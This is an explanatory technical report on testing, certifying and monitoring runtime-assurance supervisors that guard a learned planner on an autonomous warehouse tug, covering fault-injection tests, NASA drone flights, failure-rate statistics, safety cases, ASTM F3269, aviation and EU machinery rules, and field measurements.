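The frozen scanner is dangerous because scans keep arriving, so the rule for missing scans never triggers. The supervisor must detect that the scan stays the same while the wheels turn. A constant delay is similar, since the brake still receives one message per cycle and only the time stamps show that the messages are old. In the last test, the readings stay clear for just over two seconds at a time, so without latching, the planner would regain control about 24 times a minute. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists such chattering among the known problems of safety filters.

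The team should also run each scenario without the fault. Otherwise, it might spend weeks fixing a sensor that had nothing to do with the collision. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that some violations happen without an injected fault, and its tool for testing cameras and laser scanners compares runs with and without the fault.

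Random scenarios are often too easy or impossible. An approach called CCTest instead uses braking distances and accelerations to calculate the hardest situations that a vehicle can still handle. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing in industry, considered it highly valuable. The tug's test with two alarms is one of these situations, because only braking at 1.33 m/s² avoids both collisions. If the pallet were 10 cm closer, no braking would avoid both, so the team could learn nothing about the arbitration from a collision.

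Most of the recent tools target the driving system itself. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), for example, looks for failures that arise between perception, planning and control, and uses the assessment of each scenario to guide the search for the next. SaFUZZ is more relevant to the tug because it tests failsafes and human takeovers together.

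### How the number of cases grows

Suppose six mechanisms can affect the tug's motion: the front protection, the rear protection, the zone map, the confidence gate, the brake's response to missing messages, and the warehouse's traffic system. They form 6 × 5/2 = 15 pairs and 6 × 5 × 4/6 = 20 triples. A seventh mechanism would raise these numbers to 21 pairs and 35 triples.

The order of the alarms matters too. Two alarms can occur in three ways, with either one first or both at once. Three alarms can occur in 13 ways, counting ties. With 15 pairs and 20 triples of alarms, the tug has 15 × 3 + 20 × 13 = 305 cases. Testing each case at four speeds and with three loads takes 3,660 tests. A single computer could simulate them in 61 hours, at one minute each. Running them in a real warehouse, at ten minutes each, would take 76 eight-hour shifts.

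This still leaves out the exact delay between alarms, which decided the outcome in the drone's take-off tests. The team therefore has to choose which cases to test, and can use the hazard analysis to do so. It should start with pairs that share an actuator, a sensor or a timer, varying the delay in steps of one supervisor cycle. Triggering many alarms in the same run would save time, but the highest-priority response could hide a fault in the others.

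Running several tugs in one warehouse adds interactions to test. Two tugs that each brake correctly can still block each other at a crossing, and ten tugs form 45 pairs. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a method for finding collisions that tests of a single vehicle miss.

### Hardware tests and NASA's flights

Simulations rely on assumptions about the hardware, so the next step is to connect the real computers to a simulated warehouse. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what engineers must examine when they join a supervisor and a fallback, including shared sensors, power, processors, communication, timing and memory. On the tug, engineers could overload the processor or lower the supply voltage while the motors start, and check whether full braking still begins within 0.3 s.

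*FaultGene* (2026) uses a language model to generate such tests for driving systems. This takes ten minutes per type of fault, compared with an estimated 12 hours by hand, though the saving is uncertain because the manual time is only an estimate. In its tests with one, three and five injected faults, faults in the control software generally did the most harm because they directly affect the vehicle's movements. This suggests testing the connection between the tug's supervisor and its brakes first.

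Under the Have Leash plan, the first tests with a moving machine may use a simulated lead aircraft that sends its position to the real wingman, so a mistake can't cause a collision. The team also tests the safety filter with both a scripted controller and the neural network, because a well-trained network may rarely do anything dangerous enough to trigger the filter. The tug's team could use a script that always drives the tug straight at a foam pallet.

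NASA went through these stages with a drone that carried several hazard monitors. Ancel, Moore and colleagues report 115 flights in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. During the first 61, from August 2021 to July 2022, the system only recorded the manoeuvres it would have ordered. In the other 54, up to October 2023, it sent those commands to the autopilot. The pilot could cut this connection with a relay.

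When several monitors requested manoeuvres at once, the system chose the one with the highest priority:

| Priority | Manoeuvre | Examples of triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | land immediately | loss of satellite navigation or a low battery |
| 2 | fly to an assigned landing site | loss of the pilot's radio link |
| 3 | hover | an obstacle less than 50 ft away |

The system could also order either kind of landing if a crash seemed likely to injure people on the ground. On one flight, it twice ordered the drone to hover near a virtual building. Later, the drone approached a virtual crowd and a building at the same time, and the system correctly chose landing at the assigned site over hovering. At another point, it chose an immediate landing over hovering, again as designed.

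In another flight, a mechanism outside the priority table intervened. The team expected a warning about a nearby building, but a weak telemetry signal triggered the autopilot's own failsafe first, and the drone turned towards a landing site. NASA's system had not chosen that turn. The pilot disconnected the research system, made the drone hover, and waited about a minute for the signal to recover. No harm followed, but the autopilot's built-in failsafes belong in the count when a team counts pairs of mechanisms.

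Ancel and colleagues report that the software produced results at least once a second and that the autopilot almost always responded as expected. The flights are good evidence that the system followed its priorities, but not that those priorities were right. For example, the immediate landing began above a dense virtual crowd in a narrow gap between two virtual buildings. The pilot took back control within seconds, so the flight couldn't show whether landing there would have been safer than hovering.

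The buildings and crowds were virtual, and the team did not damage the motors or autopilot to create real failures. Ancel and colleagues say the virtual obstacles gave good verification results but not full validation. Another program checked whether each manoeuvre was valid in the drone's current condition. It never had to reject one in flight, so the team tested rejection only in the laboratory. The team had not yet added coordination with a system that avoids other aircraft.

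Recording commands before executing them is sensible for the tug too, but repeated switching appears only when the commands take effect. If the supervisor only records that it would have braked, the tug keeps moving, and the next reading differs from the one that braking would have produced.

### What clean results prove

Suppose a machine fails in a fraction *p* of runs. The probability that *n* independent runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence, engineers set this probability to 5%:

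(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The last column of the table assumes one-minute runs, one after another.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 in 7 | 20 minutes |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 5.7 years |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 5,700 years |

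A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. If the team then fixes the fault, the earlier runs no longer count because they tested a different machine, and the team needs 3,000 new runs without a failure to support a bound of 1 in 1,000.

The rule also requires the runs to be a random sample of real operation. The 3,660 cases for the tug are deliberately unusual, so even passing all of them wouldn't give an accident rate. Repeating one scenario 3,000 times mostly shows that the system can handle that scenario. Faster computers allow more simulated runs, but if the simulator makes shiny film too easy for the scanner to detect, every run contains the same error.

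Proofs can cover part of the gap. The stopping-distance formula applies to every speed up to 4 m/s, so the team doesn't need to sample them all. If the proof's assumptions hold, such as that the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s², the tug can't hit a detected, stationary obstacle. Assumptions are often easier to test than the whole machine. If ten tugs each stop 100 times a day, the team has 3,000 brake measurements in three days. If none is below 2 m/s², the measurements support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 stops, provided that the stops are independent and the floors and loads are typical.

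The measured values contain more information than a count of passes. If the weakest of the 3,000 stops reached 2.4 m/s², the brakes have a comfortable margin, whereas 2.01 m/s² would be worrying. But extrapolating to one stop in a million assumes that the rarest stops follow the same pattern as the others, and stops on spilled oil or with a leaking brake line would not.

The team can then combine the rates for each cause, counting shared faults separately, as in the earlier risk estimate. More arbitration tests wouldn't lower the risk from the shared scanner.

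Operating experience adds evidence slowly. Ten tugs together drive 20,000 hours a year, so a year without a dangerous failure supports a rate of at most 1 in about 6,700 hours. Supporting a rate of 1 in a million hours would take 150 years without a dangerous failure. Restricting the tugs to aisles without people is a much faster way to reduce the harm a failure can do. A claim of one failure in a billion hours would have to rest mainly on proofs and on judgement about their assumptions.

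### Signs that the integration is failing

Some warning signs appear before an accident, even when every part passes its own tests:

- The supervisor intervenes often in ordinary operation. Benjumea and colleagues saw this in simulation and adjusted their robot's navigation program, because it kept planning paths too close to obstacles. The safety program still stopped the robot several times afterwards.
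- Control passes back and forth, or interventions become more frequent after a team updates a part that seems unrelated.
- A failure disappears when testers repeat the run. The cause may be a difference of a few tenths of a second, so they should vary the timing before they dismiss it.
- The machine stops closer to obstacles than the formula predicts. If the tug regularly stops 0.3 m later than expected, one team's figure for the brakes, delay or position is probably wrong.
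- Two logs disagree about which part was in control.
- A protection has never acted in any test of the whole machine. It may be unnecessary, or something may be preventing it from acting.

People can also lose track of what is controlling a vehicle. Chambers and colleagues describe a 2020 incident in which unreliable GPS and compass signals caused a drone to switch to a mode that didn't hold its position. The operator didn't notice the change at first and lost control, and the drone crashed. A team can test for this on the tug by changing modes without warning and asking the remote operator a few seconds later what is controlling the tug.

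## Making the safety case and keeping it valid after changes

Someone who didn't build the tug has to decide whether the proofs, test records and risk estimates justify letting it drive among people. Engineers organise this material in a safety case, which consists of claims about the machine, evidence for each claim, and an argument for why the evidence is enough. To support the claim that the brakes deliver at least 2 m/s², for example, they can cite 3,000 measured stops, but they must also explain why those stops represent the floors and loads of daily work.

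### The tug's top-level argument

The tug's top claim might be that, in the mapped aisles, within the zone speed limits and with approved loads, it stops before it touches a person or an obstacle. That claim needs all of the following:

| Claim | What has to be true | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | every command to the motors and brakes passes through the supervisor | wiring plans and attempts to bypass it |
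| Checking | the supervisor accepts a command only if the tug can still stop afterwards | the stopping-distance proof and model checking |
| Braking | the brakes reach at least 2 m/s² within 0.3 s | measurements on the assembled tug |
| Detection | the scanner detects everything the tug could hit, and the position error stays below 0.2 m | trials with real warehouse objects |
| Arbitration | protections that disagree still produce one safe command | the joint boundary and tests with two alarms |
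| Site | the floor is dry and forklifts stay 4 m behind | warehouse rules and inspections |

The planner is missing from the table because the argument is meant to hold for any command it proposes.

Detection is the weakest claim in the safety case. It is already false for the forks of a parked pallet truck, which lie below the laser beam. In the earlier risk estimate, shared scanner faults also caused about 92% of the dangerous actions that got through. No proof supports the claim, and the trials cover only objects that the testers chose. More evidence for Checking wouldn't help, so an assessor should ask for a second, low-mounted sensor or a ban on pallet trucks in the tug's aisles.

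A good way to examine each claim is to ask how it could be false even if all its evidence is true. For example, all 3,000 stops may have used new brake pads. In that case, the team has to test worn pads or limit how long a set stays in use.

### Joining cases from different teams

The suppliers of the brakes and the scanner will probably provide their own safety cases. Engineers join these cases by using a claim from one as evidence in another. They can use interface contracts to find numbers that don't match, but a join can fail even when all the numbers agree.

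One reason is that the joined case covers only the conditions that both separate cases cover. If the brake case covers 0 to 40 °C and the scanner case covers 10 to 30 °C, the joined case covers only 10 to 30 °C. A tug that delivers to a cold store at 4 °C is therefore outside it, even though the brake supplier's documents include that temperature.

Two teams may also rely on each other for the same protection. The brake supplier may justify a cheaper controller by arguing that the supervisor would notice weak braking, while the supervisor team omits that check because it expects a high-grade brake controller. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes an aviation rule against a related mistake, under which designers may take credit for a protective architecture only once. If they have already used a backup to justify a lower standard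 at the level of the whole system, they can't use it again to lower the standard of a part inside that system.

A supplier that built only the front or only the rear protection can't show that the two work together, so the company that assembles the tug has to make the safety case for Arbitration. Standards help little with this. ASTM (2025) began drafting a guide whose outline states that existing requirements for functions such as monitoring and alerting don't sufficiently address integration-level failures.

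Doubts about individual claims also add up. If each of the tug's six claims is 99% likely to be true, the top claim may be only 94% likely to be true.

### Strict standards for the supervisor, looser ones for the AI component

Civil aviation grades functions by development assurance level, from E up to A, the level for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Higher levels require more rigorous development and more evidence, and developers can rarely produce that evidence for a learned component.

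Run-time assurance lets engineers develop the AI component to a lower level than its function requires, provided they develop the supervisor and the fallback to the required level. According to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, a function that needs level A therefore needs level A monitors, switches and fallbacks. The fallback may perform worse than the AI component, but it must work safely wherever the AI component operates.

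The manufacturer can then use parts that would otherwise be hard to certify, such as automotive components whose source code is unavailable. ASTM also intends the current edition of its standard to let manufacturers upgrade the AI component after certification with minimal changes to the approval.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

The active edition in ASTM's catalogue is F3269-21, which the organisation approved in July 2021. It describes an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more recovery functions, which are fallbacks. For combinations of several mechanisms, ASTM requires the following:

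- The monitor selects exactly one source of commands at any time.
- If there are several monitors, an arbitrator chooses between their recommendations.
- If there are several fallbacks, the monitor has a priority scheme for choosing one, such as the lowest-risk outcome.
- The system can switch to a fallback, from one fallback to another, and back to the AI component, without harmful jolts.
- The designer accounts for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

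Choosing the lowest-risk outcome is hard when two hazards occur together. Neogi and colleagues describe a case in which one action reduces total risk more, but another makes a potentially fatal hazard nonfatal. A rule that compares only total risk would wrongly choose the first action.

The standard also defines where the AI component may operate. For each fallback *i*, the designer finds the set *D*<sub>RF*i*</sub> of states in which it can keep the machine safe, and for each monitor *j*, the set *D*<sub>M*j*</sub> of states in which it can detect misbehaviour. The permitted region is

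*D*<sub>RTA</sub> = (*D*<sub>RF1</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>RF2</sub> ∪ …) ∩ (*D*<sub>M1</sub> ∪ *D*<sub>M2</sub> ∪ …),

which means that at least one fallback and at least one monitor must work in every state.

Each fallback has to keep the whole machine safe, so teams can easily misapply this formula if they consider only the collision their own fallback prevents. Suppose a pallet is 7.4 m ahead of the tug and a forklift is 1 m behind. The front and rear teams might each list the state as covered because each team's fallback avoids one of the two collisions. Neither fallback avoids both, so the state belongs in neither set. The formula also doesn't ensure that the monitor that works in a state would select the fallback that works there. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped draft the edition, state this as an additional condition.

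The ASTM standard allows several run-time assurance systems in one machine only if they don't compete to control the same output. The tug's front and rear protections both command the brake, so the team can't certify them as two separate systems and install them side by side. They need a common monitor with an arbitrator. The standard requires the arbitrator but doesn't prescribe how it should decide, and Nagarajan and colleagues called for more research on that problem. The standard also doesn't cover the integration of hardware and software. A certificate of compliance would therefore be weak evidence for the tug's Arbitration claim.

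### Which part carries which assurance level

Fenn and colleagues compare several ways to build an AI component into an aircraft. The table shows how a function that needs level A might divide the burden:

| Arrangement | Level of each part | Difficulty with AI |
|---|---|---|
| the AI component alone | AI component A | nobody has an accepted way to show this |
| with a monitor that disconnects it | monitor A, AI component C | the function is lost after a disconnection |
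| with a backup that takes over when the AI component reports a fault | backup A, AI component C | AI components are poor at detecting their own errors |
| with a monitor and a backup | monitor and backup A, AI component C | the monitor must catch every dangerous failure |
| with a conventional channel for inputs that the AI component handles badly | all parts A | the AI component gets no relief |

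Run-time assurance corresponds to the arrangement with both a monitor and a backup. ASTM's standard accepts an AI component without any recognised development assurance. But Fenn and colleagues write that current aviation processes require at least level C assurance for the component, even when everything around it meets level A. The supervisor must also detect all of the component's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and no failure of the component may disable the supervisor. They think the supervisor can be isolated in principle, but are unsure whether the other two requirements can be met for an AI component.

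ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard for electrical and electronic faults, is more permissive. If two elements are sufficiently independent, it lets designers assign a requirement's full integrity level to one and only ordinary quality management to the other. A pair of components could therefore be acceptable in a car but not in an aircraft.

The demand to detect every failure is easier to meet for the tug than it sounds, because the supervisor checks where each command leads. It catches every wrong speed or steering command as long as the obstacle is in the scan. It can't catch a command that leads into the pallet truck's forks, which the scan misses, so the dispute over levels depends on the Detection claim.

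Teams must also decide where the AI component ends. Suppose one program removes noise from the scans and passes the result to both the planner and the supervisor. If that program belongs to the AI component, the supervisor depends on software with a lower assurance level. The team can develop the program to the supervisor's assurance level, or give the supervisor the raw scans and its own simple filter. The second option is probably cheaper for the tug, because the supervisor needs only distances.

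A confidence estimator can also upset the allocation. Some designs for cars use smaller safety margins when the estimated uncertainty or the risk of the situation is low. Fenn and colleagues object that aviation margins exist to cover unforeseen conditions, and that many small reductions can add up to an unsafe system. If the tug shortened its stopping distance whenever confidence was high, the estimator would need the same assurance level as the supervisor.

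### When the AI component relies on the fallback too often

Critics of the bargain can object that a poor AI component is dangerous even behind a perfect supervisor, because it constantly triggers the fallback, which carries its own risk. The tug's figures support this objection. At the earlier rate of one forklift collision per 10,000 stops, a planner that causes 20 stops an hour would lead to a collision every 500 hours on average, or 40 a year for ten tugs that together drive 20,000 hours. A planner that needs the supervisor only once in ten hours would reduce this to one collision every five years.

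Frequent use also gives the fallback more chances to fail. If the brakes fail in one of a million stops, they fail once every 50,000 hours with the poor planner and once every 10 million hours with the better one. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, therefore uses dangerous failures per hour to measure any protection needed more than once a year. This measure applies to the tug's brakes with either planner.

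ASTM says designers should not use run-time assurance to make up for a poor AI component, and should specify an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent frequent switching. This advice is right, but the standard defines "should" as a recommendation, so a manufacturer could comply without following it. An assessor can close this gap by adding a seventh claim, Demand, to the tug's safety case: the supervisor intervenes no more than once in ten hours of driving. The safety argument then depends partly on the planner, though much less than if it drove unsupervised.

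### Standards and law in late 2026

Road-vehicle standards divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers those that arise even when every part works as designed, such as when a scanner can't detect low objects. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance for AI components. A car's safety case has to combine the arguments made under each standard, and it can miss hazards that none of them addresses. The test car in Tempe had no broken part when its software kept reclassifying the pedestrian, so an analysis of malfunctions alone would have missed the problem.

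UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole product without prescribing its design. UNECE, the UN commission that develops international vehicle regulations, has drafted rules for automated driving based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from vehicles in service. For systems that combine several mechanisms, both approaches are more suitable than a checklist for each part, but they depend more on the assessor's skill.

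Flehmig and colleagues reported in 2026 that no finished standard covered AI in safety-critical industrial systems, and that ISO/IEC TS 22440 was still a committee draft. Until it is finished, designers can use the 2024 technical report that classifies AI by usage level. It suggests a conventional backup, a supervisor that limits the AI component's actions, or several AI components whose outputs are put to a vote. Designers can also combine these approaches.

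In aviation, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for learned components. Fenn and colleagues, two of whom sat on the committee, noted in 2023 that the draft's guidance on architecture was largely implicit. They also wrote that the first guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, did not yet support highly critical applications. Since July 2026, EU law has required several kinds of future aviation rules on AI safety components to take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

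That change is part of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which affects machines like the tug more directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the main dates:

| Date | What applies to machinery |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | the Omnibus enters into force and moves the technical duties for high-risk AI in machines out of the AI Act |
| 20 January 2027 | the Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
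| 2 August 2028 | the latest date for equivalent AI requirements to apply under the Machinery Regulation |

In principle, a manufacturer will need one conformity assessment for the machine and its AI safety component instead of two. EUROGIP cautions that this depends on detailed requirements that the European Commission still has to write. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may rely on those developed for the AI Act.

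The European Union now defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers health and safety. AI that only improves performance or convenience has no safety function under this definition. The tug's supervisor clearly has a safety function, but if people wrote all its rules by hand, it is probably not an AI system. A learned person detector that triggers the brakes would be both an AI system and a safety component.

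The planner is harder to classify because its purpose is to move goods, but its failure could endanger people if the supervisor missed the error. The manufacturer's classification therefore relies on the same argument as the safety case, and a weak Detection claim weakens both. The classification may also change, because Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* lists a further provision on the term "safety component" that applies from 2 August 2028.

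### Which changes reopen which claims

A safety case describes the machine as it was when assessed. The tug's planner may get an update every month, and staff may move the warehouse racks even more often. Repeating the whole assessment each time would be impractical, so the team needs to know which claims a change affects.

| Change | Claims to reopen | Evidence that usually remains valid |
|---|---|---|
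| retrained planner | Demand, and Detection if the tug drives differently | the stopping-distance proof and brake tests |
| new or relocated scanner | Detection, Braking, Checking and Demand | measured brake force |
| moved rack or new zone | Site, Checking, and Detection where the view changes | brake tests |
| new monitor or threshold | Arbitration and Demand | brake tests and wiring |
| new supervisor software | Routing, Checking, Arbitration, Demand and the delay in Braking | measured brake force |
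| heavier carts or different brake pads | Braking, and every distance calculated from it | scanner trials |

Rates measured with the old planner don't carry over to a retrained one. A planner that has learned to drive closer to the racks may encounter more objects in the scanner's blind spots. The team also needs to recheck the confidence estimator's threshold, since they chose it by counting the old planner's failures.

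Improvements can also do harm. Suppose a new scanner has a longer range but delivers each scan 0.1 s later. At top speed the tug now needs 5.8 m to stop instead of 5.4 m, and the gate, the zone map and the supervisor all have to use the new figure.

For each change, the team can proceed as follows:

1. List everything the change affects, including delays, processor load and data formats.
2. Mark every claim whose evidence involved the old part, then every claim that depends on those.
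3. For each marked claim, repeat the tests or write down why the old evidence still applies.
4. Test the changed part together with the mechanisms that share its sensors, actuators or timers.
5. Let the new version run on one tug at reduced speed before installing it on all ten.
6. Keep the previous version ready, and agree in advance which measurement would bring it back.

Where the AI Act governs a high-risk system directly, units of a model already on the market before the new duties apply can stay exempt as long as their design stays the same. A significant design change after that date ends the exemption and requires a full conformity assessment, which can be expensive. A manufacturer who retrains such a system should record whether the change is significant and why.

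### Field measurements

Some assumptions fail without anyone changing the machine. Brakes wear, drivers develop new habits, and a supplier switches to shinier film. UL 4600 addresses this with safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. The tug's might be:

| Measurement | Claim | Sign that the claim may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| supervisor interventions per hour | Demand | well above 0.1 |
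| deceleration in emergency stops | Braking | any value below 2 m/s² |
| gap left after an emergency stop for a stationary object | Braking or Detection | less than 0.1 m |
| objects that a worker noticed and the scanner missed | Detection | a single case |
| forklift's distance behind the tug | Site | less than 4 m |
| manual overrides | Demand or Site | an increase, or many in one place |

Ten tugs drive about 400 hours a week, so the team should expect no more than 40 interventions. If interventions were independent, the weekly count would typically vary by about six through chance, and a week with 60 would need an explanation. But interventions often come in clusters. If tugs stop twenty times for the same badly parked pallet, the team should count both twenty interventions and one problem.

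If interventions drop from 40 to five after an update, the planner may have improved or the supervisor may have stopped detecting danger. Engineers can tell which by replaying the recorded scans and commands through the previous version of the supervisor. They should also compare similar aisles and shifts, because a tug that spends a week in an empty hall needs few interventions whatever its condition.

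Near misses give earlier warning than accidents. The stopping distance includes 0.2 m for position error, so a tug that stops 5 cm from a pallet has used 15 cm of that allowance, even if its brakes only just met their guarantee. If the brakes did better than guaranteed, some other figure in the calculation must be off by more than 15 cm. One such stop justifies an investigation, because a collision could happen before there is a statistically clear increase in near misses.

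Overrides can show where the tug is stopping unnecessarily. If workers keep releasing the brakes by hand at the same crossing, the safety zone there may be too wide, or the tug may be stopping for something harmless. The team should correct the cause before workers start releasing the brakes without looking.

The company has to plan its response before a measurement crosses its limit. Otherwise, all ten tugs could keep driving while people argue about lost deliveries. If the Braking claim fails, the company could take the affected tug out of service. If the Demand claim is in doubt, it could limit all tugs to 2 m/s, at which they need only 1.8 m to stop, until the team has found the cause. If the Detection claim fails, the tug has to stay out of the aisles where the objects it misses occur, because even at a lower speed it won't brake for an object it can't detect.
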